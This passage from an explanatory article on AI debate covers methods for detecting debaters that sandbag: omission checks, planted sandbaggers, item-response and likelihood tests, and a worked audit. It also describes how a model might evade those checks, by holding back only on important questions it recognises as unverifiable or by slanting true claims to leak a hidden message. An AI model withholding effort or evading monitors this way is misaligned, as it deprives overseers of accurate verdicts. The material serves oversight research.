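The most obvious substitute for an answer key is the judge's preference, which evaluators already use as the reward when they fine-tune debaters. As with the bluffing critics, it is a poorer guide for the honest side than for the dishonest one. In the login example, the copy arguing that the code is unsafe could learn to win by describing the slow database queries more vividly. Its win rate would rise without the judge ever hearing about the hole. An advanced model might also resist the training.

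Haroen and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to recover withheld ability without a key or a demonstration. If a debater sandbags because of what it believes will follow from the verdict, fine-tuning it on invented documents could change that belief. However, they used the method only to expose a hidden tendency, which in the sandbagging test meant making Kimi perform worse. Whether the method can recover withheld arguments is untested.

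Researchers could measure all of this directly with a password-locked debater. The experiment might run as follows.

1. One team picks a model and trains it to debate at full strength with the password. Without it, the model writes fluent arguments that leave out the passage that decides the question.
2. The team measures the model's rating with and without the password, separately for correct and incorrect answers.
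3. A second team, which does not know the password, tries to restore the model's strength with prompts, demonstrations and judge preference.
4. The first team calculates how much of the rating gap has closed, and counts how often the missing passages have returned.

The fourth step needs both measures because a debater can regain its rating through style alone. It also needs questions whose decisive passages are known, so the experiment has to use texts like the short stories.

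Suppose that the truth advantage is again 200 rating points and the lock lowers the honest side's rating by 300, which cuts judge accuracy from 76% to 36%. If the second team recovers 80% of the lost points, the honest side is still 60 points short, and accuracy is 69%. An evaluator who had applied the same methods to an ordinary debater could use those 60 points as a first guess at how much ability a sandbagger might still be hiding. The guess would probably be too low, because ability that researchers lock may be easier to recover than ability that a model deliberately withholds.

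## Checking whether a debater held back

Recovery methods work best when researchers already know that a model is underperforming, but an evaluator usually has only a finished debate and its verdict. Four checks can help show whether a debater held back, though none can prove that it made a full effort. The one that takes the least work comes first, because it may show that the judge was at fault.

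### Does the debater know more than the judge?

A debater can help only a judge who knows less than it does and uses what it reports. If either condition fails, a poor result is not evidence that the debater held back.

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues measured both conditions in their proposer-critic debates, using 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids. In each of five pairings, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker one judged. The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points (out of 100) and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, such as tracing the program on an input.

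| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

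The last two gains are statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the study could have missed a real gain of three to five points.

To find out whether the critic knew more than the judge, the researchers compared the critic's agree-or-disagree decisions with the judge's verdicts when it saw only the solution. The critic was better in the three pairings where debate helped. In the other two, it was slightly worse (gpt-oss) or only 0.7 points better (the smaller Qwen pairing). A more obvious measure, whether the debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, did not predict where debate helped, because this was true in all five pairings.

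The judges in the two unsuccessful pairings also did less checking once a critic had spoken. Both conditions failed in both of those pairings, so the five pairings can't show which condition matters more. Claude Opus rated the judges' behaviour and no person checked its ratings, but a few wrong ratings could not explain a fall from 82% to 31%.

One gpt-oss transcript shows why this check should come first. The proposer's program printed 4 for input 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic identified that input as the failing case. The judge then wrote a table that wrongly described the program as having a special rule for 0, and approved the program with 99% confidence. An evaluator who saw only the verdict might have suspected the critic of not reporting the bug.

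The size of the gain also depended on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774 and the debate score barely changed, so the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. They treat the lower figure as more reliable. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because it began to return badly formatted verdicts. An evaluator should therefore try at least two judge prompts before drawing conclusions about the debaters.

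Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the solution and that message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions. A rebuttal helped the weakened judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but those debaters had trained for it. An untrained critic can remove most of the benefit of debate by holding back in its first message, so an audit should focus on that message.

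Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring the critic's advantage on a small sample of questions with known answers before relying on debate. If the critic has no advantage, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the ability or is hiding it. An advantage doesn't rule out sandbagging either. The critics in the study had been given no reason to sandbag, yet by the study's error counts they endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong solutions, so it would be hard to notice if a critic endorsed a few more on purpose.

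### What did the debater leave out?

The second check compares the arguments a debater made with those it could have made. The evaluator can ask the same model in a separate conversation for the strongest evidence supporting its assigned answer, and can also have another model search for evidence.

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on teams of cooperating models. Each model held some private clues, and only the combined clues revealed the right answer. In every round, the researchers recorded each model's public answer and also asked it the same question privately, telling it that nobody would see the reply. They counted a model as withholding dissent when its private answer had differed from the majority's but it publicly stated the majority's answer.

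Models withheld more when instructed to value cohesion and less when instructed to be honest. Models that reason before answering withheld less dissent overall, but they tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues that pointed to the correct one. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model without such reasoning, shared more of the decisive clues, and its teams gained more from discussion.

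In debate, each side is supposed to present only its own evidence, so an evaluator should count only omissions that hurt the debater's own case. The possible results are:

| Who finds the evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The debater, in private and in the debate | The debater left nothing out here. |
| The debater, in private only | It withheld the evidence, ran out of words or thought another point stronger. |
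| Only the other model | The debater overlooked the evidence or hid it both times. |
| Nobody | The check can't detect the omission. |

The second row is the most suspicious, but the comparison is fair only if both conditions allow the same number of attempts. A debater that finds a passage in half of its attempts will find it at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. If the evaluator asks privately five times and the debater wrote only one draft in the debate, even a debater making a full effort will seem to withhold a great deal.

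Where the evaluator knows which passage settles each question, it is possible to estimate what the omissions cost. Let s be the share of debates in which the honest side uses that passage, u the judge's accuracy when it does, and v the accuracy when it doesn't. Then

accuracy = s × u + (1 − s) × v.

Suppose the debater uses the passage on 70% of the questions (s), and the judge is right on 90% of those (u) and 44% of the rest (v). Accuracy is then 76%. If the model privately names the passage on 85% of the questions, using it on all of those would raise accuracy to about 83%. The seven-point loss is a rough estimate, because the questions on which the debater omits the passage may also be harder to judge.

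To check a single verdict, the evaluator can add the omitted evidence to the transcript, let the opponent reply, and give the revised transcript to a fresh copy of the judge. If the verdict changes, the omission mattered, whatever the reason for it.

A sandbagging model can also give a weak answer in private, especially if it recognises the private question as part of a test. Mansuri and colleagues do not treat the private answers they collected as the models' true beliefs. The second model guards against weak private answers if it can find the evidence and has no motive to hide it. These conditions are harder to meet when the debater is the most capable model available.

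### Planting known sandbaggers

The third check is to make some debaters underperform on purpose. This shows how much the verdict depends on their effort and whether the evaluator's other checks would detect the underperformance.

*Debate with Sandbagging*, a student project from an AI safety bootcamp, tested the first of these on 15 questions about QuALITY stories. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini debated, and GPT-4.1-mini judged. In some debates, teams took turns speaking. The judge's accuracy dropped when a prompt told all but one member of the team with the correct answer to sandbag. The write-up doesn't give a figure for the drop, and each condition ran only once.

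The direction of the result is plausible, but 15 questions are far too few to establish it. To compare accuracies p₁ and p₂ in two separate sets of debates, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each set needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

debates. For accuracies of 76% and 64%, this is 7.84 × 0.4128 / 0.0144, or about 225. The table applies the formula to several handicaps, using the earlier example in which the honest side leads by 200 rating points at full strength.

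| Handicap on the honest side | Judge accuracy | Debates needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 70% | about 860 |
| 100 points | 64% | about 225 |
| 200 points | 50% | about 50 |
| 300 points | 36% | about 20 |

With 15 debates in each set, an evaluator would have only about an 11% chance of detecting a fall from 76% to 64%. The evaluator could catch a debater that deliberately loses, but would probably miss one that argues slightly worse than it could.

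Using the same questions in both sets reduces the number of debates needed. If planting a sandbagger turns 16% of the verdicts from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, about 107 questions, each debated twice, would be enough. That makes 214 debates instead of 450.

The student project also left one debater on the team making a full effort. In an ordinary debate, the sandbagger has no teammate to make the point it leaves out, so sandbagging could do more damage.

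To test the other checks, the evaluator should mix planted sandbaggers with ordinary debaters and hide which are which. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, investigators won only if they assigned at least 90% confidence to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to any benign model, and supported each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear. They did fairly well in a practice game with simple sandbaggers, missing only one, but did not repeat that success in the main game. An evaluator should therefore also plant sandbaggers that are hard to spot, not only debaters prompted to "argue badly".

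### Looking for statistical signs

A debater's results over many questions may contain a pattern that isn't visible in any single transcript. One way to look for such a pattern comes from tests that clinical psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. On two-choice questions, someone who doesn't know the answers should get about half right, and someone who gets far fewer right must know the answers to avoid them. On 100 questions, 41 or fewer correct answers would be significantly below chance.

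*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried the below-chance test on small language models instructed to underperform. According to the follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), none of the 12 test conditions produced a score significantly below chance. Llama-3-8B mostly followed the instruction by favouring one answer position, whichever answer was there. An evaluator could use the test when asking a debater for its direct answer, but not on debates, because a weak debater can lose 90% of its debates to a strong opponent even if it tries to win every one.

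Another method looks for failures on questions that the model should find easy. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, took it from educational testing. Their formula for the chance that a model passes a question is

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function. A model that passes hard questions and fails easy ones has an improbable pattern, even if its total score looks normal.

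The researchers tested this on 196 harmful requests, where refusing counts as a pass. Prompts told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, so the models were hiding their usual willingness to comply. When calibrated to flag 10% of ordinary models, the test caught 90% of the models that changed their behaviour only in their weakest category and 97% of those that changed it only after a trigger phrase. It caught just 35% of those that changed on every question, because they looked like ordinary models with a different ability. Comparing each model with its own earlier results caught 84% of that group.

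The formula has the same form as the Elo formula, with the question's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating, so an evaluator should be able to adapt the method to debate, but would first need results from many other debaters on the same questions and against the same opponents. A flag would also be weak evidence by itself. If one debater in twenty sandbags, and the test catches 90% of sandbaggers and wrongly flags 10% of the others, about two-thirds of the flagged debaters did not sandbag.

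Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, try to predict what sandbagging should look like. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. In their version, the agent takes 50 tests of dangerous ability. Each answer scores from 0 for a safe response to 90 for an extremely dangerous one, and the agent aims for high scores. If its total reaches a limit, the developer shuts it down. Otherwise, the agent is released and can act freely for a further period.

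The researchers calculate the agent's best strategy, which is usually to hold back for part of the test. They then compare how likely the observed scores are under two explanations:

likelihood ratio = P(scores | incapable model) / P(scores | optimal sandbagger).

The test assumes that the model is sandbagging and rejects that assumption only if the ratio is high enough. A lower ratio therefore means only that the model may be sandbagging.

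With a lenient limit, the agent can start with its most dangerous option, which scores 90 three-quarters of the time, while an incapable model scores 90 only 1% of the time. An early 90 is therefore 75 times as likely from a sandbagger as from an incapable model, and in simulations with a limit of 500 points the test separated the two almost perfectly. With a limit of 100 points, the agent can give only one such answer. Its best strategy is to act harmless almost from the start, which makes it look like an incapable model. The test became almost useless when the period of freedom was only twice as long as the evaluation.

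The evaluator must know the spread of scores each option produces and the limit the agent believes applies. The calculation also assumes that the agent plays its best strategy exactly and that an incapable model always chooses the weakest option. Dyer and colleagues accept that an advanced agent might expect the test and sandbag more subtly.

A persuasion test could come close to this set-up if a developer refused to release any model that won too many debates. Even then, the evaluator wouldn't know how often each way of arguing wins. And someone who needs to trust one verdict about one piece of code has no series of scores to analyse.

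### When the model tries only on questions with known answers

Most of these checks rely on questions that the evaluator can already answer. A model that recognises such questions could pass these checks by arguing well on them, and hold back only where the result matters and nobody can verify it.

The recovery experiments give some support to this objection, since full effort on one test did not carry over to another and Kimi K2.6 sandbagged only when a note raised the stakes. Taylor and colleagues also warn that sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended tasks than on the tasks they used, which had clear right answers.

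Evaluators can respond by making test questions look like real ones. To test a model that reviews code, they can put a new fault into unreleased code from the same project and leave the prompt and the stated stakes unchanged. This should work against a model that can only recognise public benchmarks. But a planted fault may look artificial, and evaluators can plant only faults that they understand. A model could learn to sandbag only on faults too subtle for evaluators to understand.

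Another check is to have experts investigate a random sample of real verdicts afterwards. If they investigate 5% of verdicts, a model that holds back in 20 debates has a 64% chance of having at least one of those debates examined, and a model that holds back in 45 has a 90% chance. The model can't tell which debates to treat as tests, because nobody has chosen them yet. But if it holds back only once, the chance is 5%. The experts also have to be able to find the answer, and even then they would only have shown that the model left out an argument, which might be an honest mistake.

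Evaluators can also have models debate questions whose answers will only be known later, such as the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run. No answer key exists during the debate, so the model can't use one to infer that the question is only a test. But the result may come too late for the decision the debate was meant to inform.

Dyer and colleagues suggest hiding from the model how strict the evaluation is and how much freedom it would gain by passing. In a debate, the evaluator could likewise hide which verdicts will lead to action. A model that can't tell important debates from routine ones has to hold back in many of them, so random investigation is more likely to catch it. This works less well when the subject reveals the stakes, as a question about a security system probably would.

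These replies make frequent sandbagging riskier for the model, but they are much less effective against a model that holds back once, on a question it correctly recognises as important. In that case, searching for omitted evidence is the most useful check, because it can be done on the debate itself without an answer key.

### Winning with a slanted choice of true claims

A debater can also try its hardest to win while using the debate for another purpose, as in the mathematical model that Holland and colleagues published in September 2026. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe. Several true arguments would work, and the debater picks those that hint at neglected maintenance, a question the judge was never asked to decide.

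In the model, the debater reports a probability in each round and an opponent challenges any report that is too far from its own estimate. The debater moves every report by a small amount Δ, up or down according to the hidden message. No single report is wrong enough to lose a challenge. Over T rounds, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to

min(1, Δ²T),

so doubling the number of rounds can double it until the whole message is out.

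Holland and colleagues propose also letting the opponent challenge the average error over the last W rounds. Averaging removes most of the random error but leaves a steady slant. In their analysis, a debater with a slant large enough for this check to detect wins at most one time in 150, while an honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The check makes more work for the judge, and catching a slant half as large takes four times as many rounds.

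The theorem concerns information that the debater adds, not arguments that it withholds, and ordinary debates don't consist of numerical reports. An evaluator can still borrow the idea by reading many debates together and checking whether a model's choice of true points keeps favouring the same product, person or policy, a pattern that the verdict alone would not reveal.

### A worked audit

This example reuses the login function with a security hole from earlier, but with two different models and invented figures. Model X argues that the code is unsafe but mentions only the slow database queries and missing comments. Model Y answers both points, and the judge decides that the code is safe. Before anyone releases the code, the evaluator goes through the checks.

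1. **Knowledge.** On 200 older pieces of code whose faults are now known, X classified 84% correctly and the judge, working alone, 70%. After reading X's first argument, the judge reached 82%. It had traced the code itself in 46 of the 50 transcripts that the evaluator read. X can evidently help this judge, and did so on those questions.
2. **Omissions.** X wrote one draft in the debate, so the evaluator asks it once, in a separate conversation, for the strongest reasons not to release the code. X lists the same two complaints and adds that the login function accepts an expired password. A third model, Z, finds the same fault. The evaluator adds it to the transcript and lets Y reply. Three fresh copies of the judge all change their verdict to "unsafe".
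3. **Planted sandbaggers.** In an earlier trial, the evaluator had told X to leave out the main fault in 40 debates and to argue normally in 40 others. The omission check flagged 32 of the first group and 6 of the second. A flag is therefore about five times as likely when X is sandbagging (80% against 15%). If the evaluator had put the chance of sandbagging at 5% before the audit, it is now about 22%.
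4. **Statistical signs.** X's results on the 200 older pieces of code show no unusual failures on easy questions. This barely changes the estimate, since X could have held back on this code alone.

At 22%, the evaluator can't fairly accuse X of sandbagging, because X had only 150 words and may have misjudged which complaint would persuade the judge. But X's motive doesn't affect the decision about the verdict, because the judge approved the code without hearing about a fault that changes its judgment.

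The evaluator discards the verdict, holds back the release and sends the login function to an engineer. If all three copies of the judge had still decided that the code was safe after hearing about the expired password, the evaluator could have kept the verdict but reported the omission and limited the approval to the faults that the judge had considered. If neither X nor Z had found anything missing, the evaluator could have accepted the verdict with a note that the omission check had missed 8 of the 40 planted cases.
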